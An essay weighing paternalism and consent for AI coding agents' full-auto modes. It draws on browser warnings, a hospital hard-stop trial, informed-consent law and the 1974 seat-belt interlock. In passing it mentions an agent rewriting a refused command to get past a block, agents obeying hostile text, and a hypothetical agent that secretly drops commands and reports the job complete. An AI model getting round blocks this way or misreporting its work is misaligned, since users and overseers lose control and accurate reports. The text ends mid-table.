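The warning's new wording alone raised the share of users who turned back by 1.2 percentage points, and the gray design raised it by another 26. After Google released that version to everyone, the share rose from 37 to 62 percent, and it was still 61 percent around the start of 2015. That implies a click-through rate of 39 percent, though the figure is now almost twelve years old.

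Understanding improved much less. In a survey with two possible answers, 49.2 percent of people who saw the new text correctly identified the threat, which is no better than guessing, compared with 37.7 percent of those who saw the old text. The new text also didn't help people identify which of their data was at risk.

The redesign is a very clear example of what Hausman and Welch describe as steering without persuasion. Still, it seems defensible. Most people want to avoid having their passwords stolen, a decision made in a second and a half involves little deliberation, and somebody who knows that the faulty certificate is on their own test server can proceed with two clicks. Felt and colleagues found that users became more cautious, but they couldn't tell which warnings concerned real attacks, so they couldn't measure whether users' judgment improved. If a vendor made "deny" the bright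 button on an agent's prompt, users might likewise refuse more commands, both dangerous and harmless.

More recently, Google has tried to keep warnings rare. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask permission before a user's first visit to any public site without a secure connection. In a trial of that setting, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, according to Cloudwards' *Google Chrome Will Make HTTPS Default in October 2026*. That figure measures how often people see the warning, not how they respond to it, but a rare prompt gives them less practice at dismissing it.

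### Websites that allow no exceptions

On some websites, the browser gives the user no way past a certificate error. The rule comes from RFC 6797, an internet standard by Hodges, Jackson and Barth (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*. It works in three steps:

1. During a connection without errors, the site tells the browser to use only secure connections from then on, for a period that the site chooses.
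2. The browser stores this policy and changes any insecure link to the site into a secure one.
3. If a later connection has any certificate error, however minor, the browser must end it.

Hodges and colleagues advise browser makers to offer "no user recourse", so the user can only wait and try again. They write that letting people click through is "a recipe for a man-in-the-middle attack". An attacker between the user and a bank could steal the cookies that keep the user logged in and then impersonate the user.

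This hard stop is easier to justify than many others, for two reasons. First, the site requests it, so the browser maker isn't acting only on its own view of what is good for users. A bank that requests it, for example, is partly protecting its own service. Second, the site has committed to keeping its certificates in order, so a certificate error there is probably more suspicious than one on a neglected hobby site.

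The policy can still block legitimate visits. If a company carelessly extends it to all its subdomains, any without a secure connection become unreachable. A visitor who only wants to read a site's opening hours can't get in, even if they know that its certificate expired just an hour ago. Hodges and colleagues allow that browsers might let users delete a stored policy, but say that this should be a deliberate act and not something people get used to clicking through. Anthropic's variable for removing the deletion prompt follows a similar principle, because users have to set it before they start the program, when they aren't trying to get past a blocked command.

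### The prescribing alert that an ethics board stopped

Hospitals have an even worse problem with ignored warnings. Clinicians leave their orders unchanged after between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts, according to research cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains how false alarms can get clinicians into the habit of dismissing alerts, so that they also miss the ones that matter.

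In a randomized trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger alert for orders that would combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia to one of two groups. In the first group, the computer blocked the order, and the prescriber had to phone the pharmacy to continue. In the second, a pharmacist called the prescriber to express concern, which was the usual practice.

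The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 percent) in the group with the block, and on 20 of 148 occasions (13.5 percent) in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of reordering the drug were about an eighth as high with the block.

The university's research ethics board stopped the trial after six months because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, says none of them came to harm. Strom, however, is quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* as saying that the alert worked extremely well but "actually hurt people". The People's Pharmacy reports that some patients waited up to three days because the prescriber got distracted.

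If clinicians in the first group had behaved like those in the second, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have ended without a reorder, instead of 111. By this rough calculation, the block changed about 85 orders, and the four delays in necessary treatment amount to one for every 21 of them. The block did more good than harm only if avoiding 21 risky combinations prevented more injury than one delay caused. The trial's main result can't settle this because it measures orders, not bleeds. A patient who needed the drug and didn't get it could even count as a success on that measure.

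A later systematic review led by Powers, reported by TechTarget, concluded that hard stops have an important role, but that hospitals should check for possible harms and involve users in designing them. In one of the studies it covered, clinicians accepted hard stops well, probably because they seldom saw one.

### A user who has already decided

A nudge takes little effort but is unlikely to achieve much once a user has decided on full-auto. The browser data suggest that good design affects people while they are deciding, and that extra steps afterwards do little. Someone who has typed `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, read the warning and accepted it has already been through the equivalent of Firefox's three clicks. A vendor that wants to discourage full-auto should therefore focus on the screen where people turn it on.

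A nudge also cannot influence a user who is asleep. The program must then run the command, refuse it or wait, so Thaler and Sunstein are right that some default is unavoidable here. But a developer who knowingly turned off approval prompts has already chosen to let it run.

A hard stop works even when the user is asleep, but how much harm it does depends on what the user knows that the system doesn't. The hospital's computer checked two drug names, while the doctor could see the patient and might know that this infection needed this antibiotic that day. Similarly, a program that checks commands can detect that one will delete a directory, but may have no record that the developer copied everything to another disk an hour earlier. Doctors could act on what they knew by making a phone call, but even that small step left patients waiting. An agent can at least often rewrite a refused command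 without waking anyone.

The hospital alert wasn't purely paternalistic, because it restricted doctors to protect their patients. Restricting people for someone else's sake is usually much easier to justify than restricting them for their own. A vendor might still be able to justify a hard stop that protects only the user, even though the hospital's did too much harm to continue. The board stopped the trial to protect patients, not the independence of doctors, and the patients who waited hadn't agreed to accept the alert's mistakes. A developer can choose a mode with hard stops and accept its mistakes, or decline it and accept the risk of losing files.

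## Patients who waive informed consent

The patients who waited for their drugs in the Philadelphia trial had never agreed to take that risk, but other patients deliberately give up control over their treatment. Some tell the surgeon they don't want to hear what might go wrong, and some ask the doctor to choose for them. Courts and ethicists have spent decades working out when a doctor may honor these requests, and many of their conclusions apply to a user who tells an agent to stop asking for approval.

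### Declining the facts or the decision

In 1964 Ralph Cobbs had surgery for a small ulcer. His surgeon explained the operation but not its risks, several of which occurred. About 5 percent of such operations injure the spleen. Cobbs's bled so badly that the surgeon removed it, and later Cobbs had half his stomach removed. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), the Supreme Court of California held that a doctor must disclose whatever is material to the patient's decision, since weighing medical risks against one's own hopes and fears takes no medical skill. One exception is that a doctor need not disclose risks to a patient who asks not to hear them. The doctor must produce evidence of this in court, so a surgeon who relies on a waiver has good reason to record it in writing.

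The legal scholar Alan Meisel (1979), in *Exceptions to the Informed Consent Doctrine*, classed waiver as an exception to the usual duty, alongside incompetence and the doctor's privilege to withhold harmful news. Grimm (2007), in *Informed Consent for All! No Exceptions*, lists what a patient must know before a waiver counts. The list comes from a later edition of a textbook that Meisel co-wrote:

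1. Doctors have a duty to tell patients about a treatment.
2. Patients have a right to decide about it.
3. The doctor can't begin without consent.
4. The patient may consent or refuse.

All four concern the patient's rights, not medical facts. This partly explains how anyone can make an informed decision to stay uninformed. Cobbs could have waived disclosure without hearing the figure for spleen injuries, as long as he knew he was entitled to hear it.

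Grimm adds that patients can give up the information, the decision or both, and that a patient who only wants help in deciding has given up neither. Doctors have most trouble with patients who refuse the information but keep the decision. Many users of coding agents do the same, like the testers who approved dangerous commands at a glance. A developer who turns on full-auto does roughly the opposite, handing over the individual decisions but still able to read the log later. *Practical approaches to the tasks of preserving autonomy and respecting vulnerability* describes a careful medical version of this for critically ill patients, called informed assent, in which the patient hears the relevant facts and then leaves the decision to the clinician.

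### Whether people may refuse to know

Some writers think patients should not be able to waive informed consent. In *Resolving the Uncertainty Following Harman v Director of Proceedings*, Crombie (2020) reviews the arguments as they apply to New Zealand, where a High Court judge had left the question open. One opponent, Ost, holds that being informed is part of being an autonomous agent, so people can't give it up while keeping the status their rights depend on. Ost also thinks that a patient who ignores relevant facts is deciding irrationally. In *The Vagaries of Informed Consent*, Smith reports Terrance McConnell's view that doctors need not accept a waiver, because it is valid only if it is itself informed.

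On the other side, Davies points out that medical news can cause distress and stigma, and that people who are forced to hear it are not directing their own lives. Herring and Foster complain that "autonomy becomes tyrannous" when nobody may delegate a decision. Gerald Dworkin argues that if a patient has knowingly and freely asked not to be informed or consulted, trying to get informed consent violates the patient's autonomy.

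The case for allowing waivers seems stronger. Ost's argument would make it irrational to leave one's tax return to an accountant without hearing the details. Smith notes that many people hand over medical decisions because they realize that people tend to make them badly, which is a good reason.

Forcing information on people can be cruel as well as pointless. In *The Right and Rite of Informed Consent*, Andrews describes a clinician at a mental hospital who reads a patient a list of his rights while he pleads with her to stop. Forcing information on people wrongs them if they know there is something to hear, have clearly asked not to hear it, and will bear the consequences themselves. Asking once whether they are sure doesn't wrong them, nor does mentioning that risks exist if they seem to think there are none.

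Crombie would set a stricter standard for waivers as the risk rises. She would probably not accept one where serious harm is likely, or where the doctor thinks the patient would refuse the treatment if they knew the facts. The second limit also applies well to agents. Suppose a vendor's program detects working credentials for a company's live database on a developer's laptop. Many developers would not start a full-auto run if they knew this, so the program should alert them before the run begins. But the discovery is no reason to bring back confirmations for everything else.

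Declining confirmations is in one way more like declining a screening test than an operation, because the person stays exposed to harm that the check might have caught. In *Truman v Thomas* (1980), which concerned a woman who died of cervical cancer after going without Pap smears, the Supreme Court of California held that a doctor must explain the risks of declining a recommended test. In *Informed Dissent*, Friedman (1981) treated this as a new corollary of informed consent, under which a refusal must also be informed. A user who turns off confirmations should therefore know what they were for.

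### What a blanket "yes" leaves out

Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* that consent is itself a waiver. Cutting someone open is normally a serious assault, and a patient who consents to surgery waives the prohibition on it for one operation. Everyone's other obligations remain, so the surgeon still may not operate drunk, lie about the result or take out another organ for research. They add that consent can never be fully specific, and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better.

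On this view, consent mainly protects patients from assault, deceit and exploitation, and they need enough information to see which expectations they are setting aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry objects that if a patient misunderstands a serious risk after a clear and honest explanation, the doctor should still try again, even though nobody has deceived the patient. The purpose of consent must therefore include some concern for understanding as well as protection from abuse.

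Manson and O'Neill's view is still a useful way to understand a full-auto setting. The user sets aside the expectation that the agent will ask before it acts, but not the expectations that it will work on the task, ignore instructions from strangers and report honestly what it did.

Similarly, the Supreme Court of California treats it as possible negligence if a surgeon performs the agreed operation and an undisclosed complication follows, but as battery if the surgeon performs a substantially different operation. The court cites a patient who agreed to exploratory surgery and had a breast removed, and another who went in for a hernia operation and had both ovaries removed. A practical guide to cosmetic skin surgery, also called *Informed Consent*, says that a form authorizing "any test/procedure/surgery" isn't valid, and that consent to one way of resurfacing the skin doesn't cover another.

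In the overnight job of moving a codebase to a new library, clearing the build folder is part of the operation. If the new library breaks half the tests, that is a complication, and the developer accepted the risk of it. Uploading the customer list to an outside service would be a different operation. The developer may have accepted that nothing would stop the agent from doing this, but that isn't the same as permitting it, so blocking the upload takes away nothing they authorized. Waking them up to ask would go against their choice not to be asked. For actions outside the task, blocking the action and continuing the work therefore fits the waiver better than prompting the developer.

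### Consent to research that nobody has planned

Medical research has a kind of consent that closely resembles a full-auto setting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Informed Consent* entry, US regulations since 2018 have let people who give blood for one study authorize its use in later ones without being asked about each. These regulations, known as the Common Rule, cover federally funded research on people and call this broad consent. Researchers must describe the types of research that may follow and how long they may keep the samples. Unless they plan to send details later, they must also warn donors that they won't hear about particular studies and that they might have refused some of them.

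That last warning is unusually frank. The equivalent for an agent would be a warning that it will probably do some things the user would have turned down.

When researchers rely on donors' broad consent for a new study, an ethics board checks that the study falls within what the donors agreed to. If someone has refused broad consent, the board can't later waive the consent requirement for them. Donors can also withdraw, though not from a study that has already used their blood. The Stanford entry finds waivers easiest to accept when people can take them back, as when a patient tells the doctor to decide unless the patient asks to take over again. Users can usually take back a full-auto setting in the same way, although they have little chance to do so while asleep.

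Critics object that nobody can give informed consent to a study that doesn't exist yet. Grimm shares this worry and wants researchers to take extreme care when explaining how they might later use people's genetic material. A private company's plan for a national genetic database in Iceland included everyone who didn't opt out. Three-quarters of the country supported the plan, but Grimm wonders how many understood who could access their data.

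One answer, from some of the philosophers the Stanford entry cites, is that consent stays valid if patients realize they understand a treatment poorly and prefer it anyway. A donor who has no idea what future researchers will study, but trusts the board to keep out anything outrageous, has made a sensible decision about something they do understand. The decision depends heavily on the board, because without it the donor would have to trust every future researcher.

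Claude Code's classifier has a similar job, since it judges actions that the user never foresaw. One advantage it has over an ethics board is that it checks the exact command, whereas a board approves a written plan and isn't there when the work happens. But board members can question the researchers and ask for changes, and the classifier can't ask the user what they meant. Most of its misses in Anthropic's tests came from misjudging how far the user's consent went, and judging the scope of consent is the main thing a board does for donors.

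The comparison supports offering classifier review more than imposing it. Research needs a compulsory board because researchers use the donor's blood for other people's purposes, while an agent is supposed to serve the user's own. Much like the donor, a developer who picks auto mode trusts a reviewer with whatever they can't foresee. Broad consent doesn't justify a vendor in imposing review on a developer who has declined it by picking bypass mode, though protecting other people might.

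### Ulysses contracts and last spring's "ask" rule

In a Ulysses contract, a patient arranges in advance for a doctor to override their later refusal of treatment. Someone with bipolar disorder, for example, may agree while well that the hospital should treat them during their next episode, even if they object at the time. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs to be let go.

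Advance directives, which are related to waivers but more common, give instructions for a time when the patient can't decide. Crombie lists the tests courts apply to them. The patient must have had capacity, meant the directive to cover the situation that has come up, and been free of undue influence, and there must be adequate evidence of all this.

A user's "ask" rule about pushing code passes these tests easily. The developer wrote it at a calm moment, with pushes in mind, and it is recorded in a settings file. But the crew ignore Ulysses because the song has taken away his judgment, while a developer who turns on full-auto in the evening is at worst a bit tired. In medicine, a competent patient's refusal counts even if she "had repeatedly consented" before changing her mind, as the Stanford entry puts it. So if the full-auto setting really contradicts the "ask" rule, the later choice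 should normally take precedence.

A full-auto setting usually doesn't contradict a user's earlier rule. Someone who wrote "ask me before any push" in spring and chooses full-auto for one long job in autumn has probably forgotten the rule. The program has to guess what they would want, and keeping the rule is the better guess, because it specifically covers pushes and the waiver doesn't mention any particular action. Delaying a push until morning also does less harm than publishing something by mistake.

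The later choice should take precedence if the user deletes the rule, says that the waiver covers it, or sees it listed at startup and suspends it. The later choice should also take precedence when the rule no longer serves its purpose. For example, a rule meant for a shared repository may still apply when the developer works in a private one, though a program can't easily detect this unless someone specifies it.

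Some users might want to bind themselves more tightly. A developer who knows that they switch off safeguards at midnight could ask for a rule that takes a day to remove. A vendor may offer such a rule but shouldn't treat an ordinary setting as one, because most people who write an "ask" rule expect to be able to change their minds.

Some Claude Code features work a little like the mast to which Ulysses had himself tied. According to Anthropic, a session that started without bypass mode enabled can't switch into it, so users have to decide before the work begins rather than after a long run of prompts. A prompt caused by an "ask" rule also leaves out the option to switch to auto mode, because auto mode would show the same prompt.

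In Claude Code, a developer's earlier waiver can override a later choice. Suppose a developer starts a session with bypass mode available and later switches to plan mode, in which the agent is supposed to explore and propose changes without making any. Anthropic explains that Claude Code doesn't enforce plan mode's blocks in such a session. The agent is still instructed not to edit, but if it tries to, the edit goes through without a prompt. The later choice should take precedence because it was more cautious and specifically about edits.

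### The responsibility dialog, element by element

Beauchamp and Faden's full list in *Informed Consent* has seven elements. The dialog that Claude Code shows before a user's first interactive session in bypass mode satisfies some of them much better than others.

| Element | How the dialog does |
|---|---|
| Competence | It checks nothing, but most people who can find the flag can understand it |
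| Voluntariness | Good for individuals, who can decline and start in another mode; missing where an employer has recorded the acceptance for its staff |
| Disclosure | A general warning, with the details left to the documentation |
| Recommendation | Clear in the documentation, which advises isolation and suggests auto mode instead |
| Understanding | Unknown, since a click shows only that somebody clicked |
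| Decision | Good, because the user chose the mode on purpose |
| Authorization | Weak, because the user accepts responsibility, which isn't the same as giving permission |

Responsibility is about who bears the loss. A patient could agree not to sue the hospital without agreeing to any operation, or agree to an operation and still sue if the surgeon botches it. Beauchamp and Faden say institutions want a form of consent that lets them assess responsibilities quickly and fairly, and the dialog fits that description well.

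Accepting the dialog is also different from authorizing the agent. A developer who has read the documentation and runs bypass mode only from scripts never sees the dialog, but may have given full and informed permission. Someone who clicked just to get rid of the dialog hasn't given that kind of permission. The same problem is common in medicine. *Ethics of the fiduciary relationship between patient and physician* quotes a description of what doctors often get from patients as "minimally informed acquiescence", and adds that many patients seem to accept or even want it.

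Grimm's four conditions raise a newer problem for people who start in auto mode, as many new users have since August. People who have worked in Manual mode know from experience that the agent asks first, that they can say no, and that nothing happens until they answer. New users who go straight from auto mode to bypass mode may have seen few of the confirmations they are giving up.

### When consent goes stale

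Claude Code's saved acceptance has no end date, whereas consent to medical treatment doesn't last forever. In Wisconsin, consent documents have to cover how long the consent is valid and the right to withdraw it, according to HealthInfoLaw's *Informed Consent*. *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and contemporary clinical practices*, a study of South African doctors, gives the general rule that a change in circumstances can undo a patient's consent unless the patient is told of the change and approves it.

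A vendor can't ask again after every update, or users would stop reading the question. The Supreme Court of California's test for disclosure helps here, since it asks what would be material to the person's decision. Three kinds of change could be:

- **The flag.** If an update lets the agent do more without asking, as Anthropic's did in May, an old acceptance doesn't cover the addition, and the vendor should ask again. If an update adds prompts, the user faces no new danger and a notice is enough, provided that it arrives before the overnight run.
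- **The tools.** Someone who accepted the risks of an agent that edits files hasn't thought about what it might do with an email account or a payment card. The natural time to ask is when the user connects the new tool.
- **The model.** A better model makes fewer blunders, but it may also find a way around an obstacle that would have stopped the old one. The vendor should ask again if its own tests show that the new model goes beyond its instructions more often or can do much more harm when it does.

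The disclosure itself should fit on one screen. The Stanford entry warns that a form covering every serious risk can get too long to understand. Probabilities may not help much either, as Grimm cites a British study in which 39 percent of stroke patients didn't know that "one in four" means 25 percent. An adequate waiver would tell the user:

- what the agent normally asks about and will now do without asking
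- the worst it could plausibly do with the files, accounts and credentials it can reach on this machine
- that it may obey hostile text, and may do things the user would have refused
- which prompts and blocks remain, including the user's own "ask" rules, and what happens if nobody answers
- what the safer alternatives are, such as a container or classifier review
- how to stop a run, what nobody can undo, and which changes will bring the question back.

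The full-auto button could read "Let the agent act without asking me", so that users know they are giving permission. They could skip the details, as patients can, as long as they know the details are available.

### Files are not bodies

The rules on medical consent grew out of the law of battery, and much of their force comes from the importance of protecting the body. The Stanford entry compares a doctor who examines a man's testicles without his consent with one who studies a mole on his cheek from across the desk. Neither doctor interferes much with the man's plans, but only the first seriously wrongs him. Losing control over a folder involves no such intrusion on the body, so overriding a user's setting is usually a smaller wrong than overriding a patient's refusal, and less demanding consent is enough for turning the setting on.

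Medical consent also mostly protects people from treatment they haven't agreed to. An agent that refuses to run a command is more like a surgeon who declines to operate, and patients have no general right to any operation they want. Crombie worries that recognizing waivers could oblige doctors to give treatment that falls short of their own professional standards. If a vendor were in a doctor's position, users would have little reason to complain about hard stops.

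But vendors haven't taken on a doctor's duties. The California judges based those duties on the patient's "abject dependence" on the doctor for information. *The fiduciary obligation of the physician-researcher in phase IV trials* explains that professionals who owe clients this kind of loyalty can give up some of it only after giving them the relevant information and warning them that they are on their own. Anthropic's dialog gives roughly that warning. A company that has told users they are responsible for the results is in a weaker position to insist on protecting them from their own decisions.

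Users also face more decisions than patients do. A patient may have one operation in ten years, while an agent can propose hundreds of actions in a night. Bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving a doctor blanket consent, and prefer them to consent to each step. Asking users to approve each of an agent's actions would bring back the stream of prompts that people stop reading, so users need broad waivers more than patients do. Users can also learn from their waivers more easily. A developer can check the results every morning and change the setting by the evening, whereas Cobbs learned of the risk to his spleen only after it was bleeding.

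## The 1974 seat-belt interlock: when an override insults the person it protects

People can resent an override even when complying takes two seconds and might save their lives. From August 1973, most new cars sold in America would not start until everyone in the front had buckled up. The device got many more people to wear seat belts, but Congress banned the requirement fourteen months later. Several philosophers have tried to explain why paternalism can disrespect people even when it helps them, and the interlock is a good test of their accounts.

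### A car that would not start

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets safety standards for cars, wanted airbags or something else that would protect people without any effort on their part. Automakers wanted more time. According to *Safety Sells*, a history from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, President Nixon met the heads of Ford in April 1971 and then told an aide to stop the airbag rules. In the negotiations that followed, the agency postponed its deadline and agreed to accept an ignition interlock in the meantime, although there was no research yet on whether one would work.

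The rule covered cars built from August 15, 1973. Automakers could comply by fitting airbags instead of the interlock, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2013). But General Motors planned only 50,000 airbag cars for the 1974 model year, so most buyers got the interlock.

Drivers had defeated the buzzers in earlier cars by knotting the belt or leaving it permanently buckled behind them. The interlock therefore let the engine start only if someone sat down first and then fastened the belt. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) points out that a driver couldn't even let the engine idle without a belt on.

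At first the interlock greatly increased belt use. Observers at 138 roadside sites found that 59 percent of drivers in 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28 percent in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. The share wearing both lap and shoulder belts rose from 7 to 48 percent. A later survey in 19 cities found 67 percent belt use in the 1974 cars. But many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock. Automotive Fleet reports a survey after the ban in which only 29.2 percent of people driving 1974 models wore belts, still more than the 21.1 percent in 1976 models.

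By a rough calculation, the interlock would have prevented about 11 percent of driver deaths in new cars for as long as people left it connected. This assumes that it got 41 percent of drivers to start wearing lap and shoulder belts, and that 10 of those 41 percentage points were people who had worn only lap belts. The estimate also relies on a review of 706 fatal crashes by General Motors engineers, who judged that lap belts would have saved 17 percent of the people killed, and lap and shoulder belts 31 percent. Allstate, an insurer that favored airbags, criticized the engineers' sample as biased, so the true figure could be quite different.

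By October 19, 1973, NHTSA had received over 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that more than 98 percent were hostile. Critics called the device cumbersome, inconvenient and an infringement on individual rights. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting until the driver buckled the bag in. An advertisement in the agency's files offered a $4.98 override called Belt-Mate to anyone who felt that the decision to buckle "should be made by you instead of Congress".

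### The argument in Congress

Congress soon reversed the decision to require interlocks, which it had not made itself. On August 12, 1974, Representative Louis Wyman of New Hampshire proposed forbidding any interlock requirement and making airbags optional. Supporters told stories of motorists stranded by faulty interlocks and appealed to individual liberty. Wyman also objected to making every buyer pay $200 to $300 more for airbags.

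Wyman's main opponent, John Moss of California, blamed the interlock on the White House's dealings with Ford and hardly tried to save it. He fought for the airbag rule instead. Claude Brinegar, the transportation secretary, had written to Moss that Congress should leave specific safety standards to regulators. Wyman won by 339 votes to 49. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the volume and vehemence of constituents' mail had impressed members, few of whom seemed to realize that they were also hurting the airbag's prospects.

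In the Senate, James Buckley and Thomas Eagleton called the interlock a regulatory error and asked whether airbags were feasible. Senators backed them by 64 to 21. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, told the president's staff that it did not favor dropping the interlock requirement and expected a "loss of safety benefit", according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974). The board still didn't oppose the bill, because the other provisions seemed worth more.

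The ban became law on October 27 as part of the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), Gerald Ford called the interlock's goal "laudable" but the device an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". He then urged everyone to wear seat belts.

The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly thought the dashboard warning light was harmless and probably helpful, the buzzer obnoxious, and the interlock an abuse of government power. She argued that drunk drivers kill other people, but those who don't wear seat belts "are endangering only themselves". This isn't quite right, since the interlock also protected front-seat passengers, some of them children, from a driver who didn't care whether they were belted.

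### What the law has allowed since

The 1974 law stopped NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or even accepting one as a way to meet its standards. Automakers could still install one voluntarily, as the agency confirmed in a letter soon afterwards, and dealers could disconnect existing ones if the buyer asked. The replacement, a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds, had almost no effect. In a study of rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 percent of drivers with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent of those with no reminder.

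In a 2004 letter to an inventor who wanted a new mandate, NHTSA still preferred to leave interlocks to automakers. A 2012 law then let the agency consider counting interlocks toward crash-test requirements. By then 86 percent of people wore belts, and the agency thought interlocks could raise this to almost 100 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *Car Makers Offered Relaxed Regulation for Installing Ignition Lock* (2013). Federal standards still can't require an interlock. The insurers' institute later tested a gentler version on 32 Maryland drivers who had recently been cited for not wearing a belt. It lets the engine start but keeps the car out of gear until people buckle up, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

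### Whose decision it was

Some of the complaints in 1974 were about being controlled, and others were about broken sensors that left people stuck in parking lots. A theory of disrespect has to explain what, if anything, would still have been wrong with an interlock that never failed and caused no delay.

Seana Shiffrin (2000) argues in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist substitutes their own judgment or agency for another person's, on a matter that is properly that person's to control, because they think their own is better. This doesn't require restricting anyone's liberty. For example, if a friend asks for help building shelves, refusing is paternalistic if you do it because you think he ought to learn to build them himself, but not if you do it because you're tired.

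On this account, the interlock was disrespectful if wearing a belt was the driver's own business and the agency imposed the device because it trusted its own judgment over the driver's. Oddly, the account might not fault Ford, which had promoted the interlock at least partly to delay airbags, a motive that required no opinion about whether drivers could look after themselves.

Mill's officer at the unsafe bridge is a hard case for Shiffrin's account of paternalism. He acts because he thinks he can judge the bridge better than the traveler, though whether to cross is the traveler's decision. That seems to fit her account, yet few travelers would feel insulted. She could reply that he only supplies a missing fact and leaves the traveler's judgment alone, but he physically turns the traveler around first.

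Stephen Darwall (2006) argues in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* that competent adults have the authority to demand that others let them make certain choices, even if they choose badly. A paternalist may care deeply about someone and be right about their welfare, but still fail to recognize that person's authority to decide. On this view, the interlock wronged a driver who had decided not to wear a belt, even if the belt would have saved the driver's life.

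This explains why good results don't remove the complaint, but it explains less well what is special about paternalism. A neighbor who takes my car without asking also ignores my authority over it, and I'd be angry, but I wouldn't feel treated like a child.

In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Daniel Groll (2012) argues that when competent people decide something about their own good, their decision should settle the matter, and other people's views about their welfare should not count. A paternalist treats the decision as one reason among several, perhaps a weighty one. On Groll's view, a regulator who carefully weighed drivers' annoyance against the benefits and still found the interlock worthwhile would have made this mistake.

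Groll accepts the surprising consequence that you can do what someone wants, because they want it, and still disrespect their will. A dealer in November 1974 might disconnect a buyer's interlock on request, but only after concluding that the buyer's irritation outweighs the added risk. The buyer gets what they asked for and never learns about the weighing. The dealer's attitude may be slightly arrogant, but the buyer seems to have little to complain about. The attitude matters more if it means the dealer would have refused had the risk seemed to outweigh the irritation.

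### What the interlock implied about drivers

Other accounts focus on the judgment behind the act. Jonathan Quong (2011), in *Liberalism without Perfection*, thinks paternalism involves trying to benefit someone because you judge them unable to manage their own affairs well, even with the relevant information. This is disrespectful because it treats an adult as lacking a capacity that free and equal citizens are supposed to have.

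By Quong's test, whether the interlock insulted drivers depends largely on why the agency thought they weren't buckling up. If it believed they forgot, the interlock was a forceful reminder. If it believed they knew the risks and would still choose badly, it judged them incapable in the way Quong describes. Each belief was probably true of some drivers. A driver who had always worn a belt had an extra grievance, because the agency had no reason to doubt that driver in particular but still required proof at every start.

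Suppose a woman hides her brother's climbing boots before a dangerous climb because she can't stand the thought of his dying. She admits that he understands the mountain better than she does and may well be right that the climb is worth it for him. She doesn't think poorly of his abilities, but he has good reason to feel that she has treated him paternalistically. Quong would have to say that something else is wrong with what she did.

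Nicolas Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015) argues that paternalistic acts are objectionable because they express the view that someone else knows better than you about a matter that is yours to decide, not because of the interference or the motive. On this account, the objection to the interlock depends on how a reasonable driver would interpret their own car not starting, whatever the private motives of Ford and Nixon. The natural interpretation was that the government didn't trust drivers to look after themselves.

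An advantage of Cornell's account is that it allows the meaning of an act to change. Marist Poll notes that the interlock made many drivers feel controlled at a time when only 11 to 14 percent of Americans wore belts. The device implied that most people's normal behavior was foolish. It would probably cause less offense now that most people buckle up out of habit. Many automatic cars today won't shift out of park unless the driver presses the brake, and hardly anyone is insulted by this, though that is partly because the brake rule also protects pedestrians.

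Secret overrides are a difficulty for Cornell. An override that nobody notices doesn't seem to express anything, yet hiding it hardly makes it more respectful. He could plausibly appeal to what the override would express if people found out, but then it can insult people who never learn of it.

### Hanna's defense of paternalism

Jason Hanna rejects the whole approach. In *In Our Best Interest* (2018), he argues that it is permissible to interfere in a person's affairs whenever this best serves their interests and doesn't wrong anyone else. On his view, the interlock should be judged by its effects. If it prevented close to a tenth of driver deaths and added a few seconds to each trip, the case for it is strong. The resentment and the stranded motorists also count, but as harms to weigh against the lives saved.

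He has a good answer to Quong in particular. A negative judgment about someone may be true, and we can recognize one weakness in a person without denying their equal status. Most people are bad at noticing a tiny risk that they run several times a day for fifty years. Admitting this about drivers is no more insulting than admitting that they can't see in the dark. Critics of paternalism also make such judgments. They stop the traveler at the bridge because they think he is mistaken, and they decide who is competent enough to be left alone.

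This seems right as far as it goes. If I'm bad at estimating how long a job will take, I'm not insulted when a friend thinks so, but I would be if he changed the date of my flight because of it. Holding an opinion about someone is different from acting on it in their place, and Shiffrin, Darwall and Groll are mainly concerned with the second. Hanna would say that changing the flight is fine if it really is best for me. His position is more consistent than objecting to all insulting interference except when it saves lives, but accepting it means accepting a great deal of interference from anyone who happens to be right.

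Conly and Hanna would both override informed choices. Conly at least limits who may do so, whereas Hanna's principle doesn't by itself distinguish a legislature from a software company. Hanna can reply that a vendor that doesn't know about a developer's backups will often be wrong about what serves the developer, so in practice his view needn't give vendors much power.

### Three agents

Suppose three developers, each using a different agent, turn on a full-auto setting, start the same overnight migration to a new library and go to bed.

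The first agent's program holds any command that would delete the user's home directory, for every user, and the vendor's documentation explains this. The second program tracks how quickly each user approves prompts and how often they later undo the agent's work. It has rated this developer as careless, so it has resumed asking them for confirmation, while other users in the same mode get no such prompts. The third program displays "full-auto" but secretly checks every command, drops those it classifies as risky and reports the job as complete.

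| Account | Same stop for everyone | Stop for a user rated careless | Hidden stop |
|---|---|---|---|
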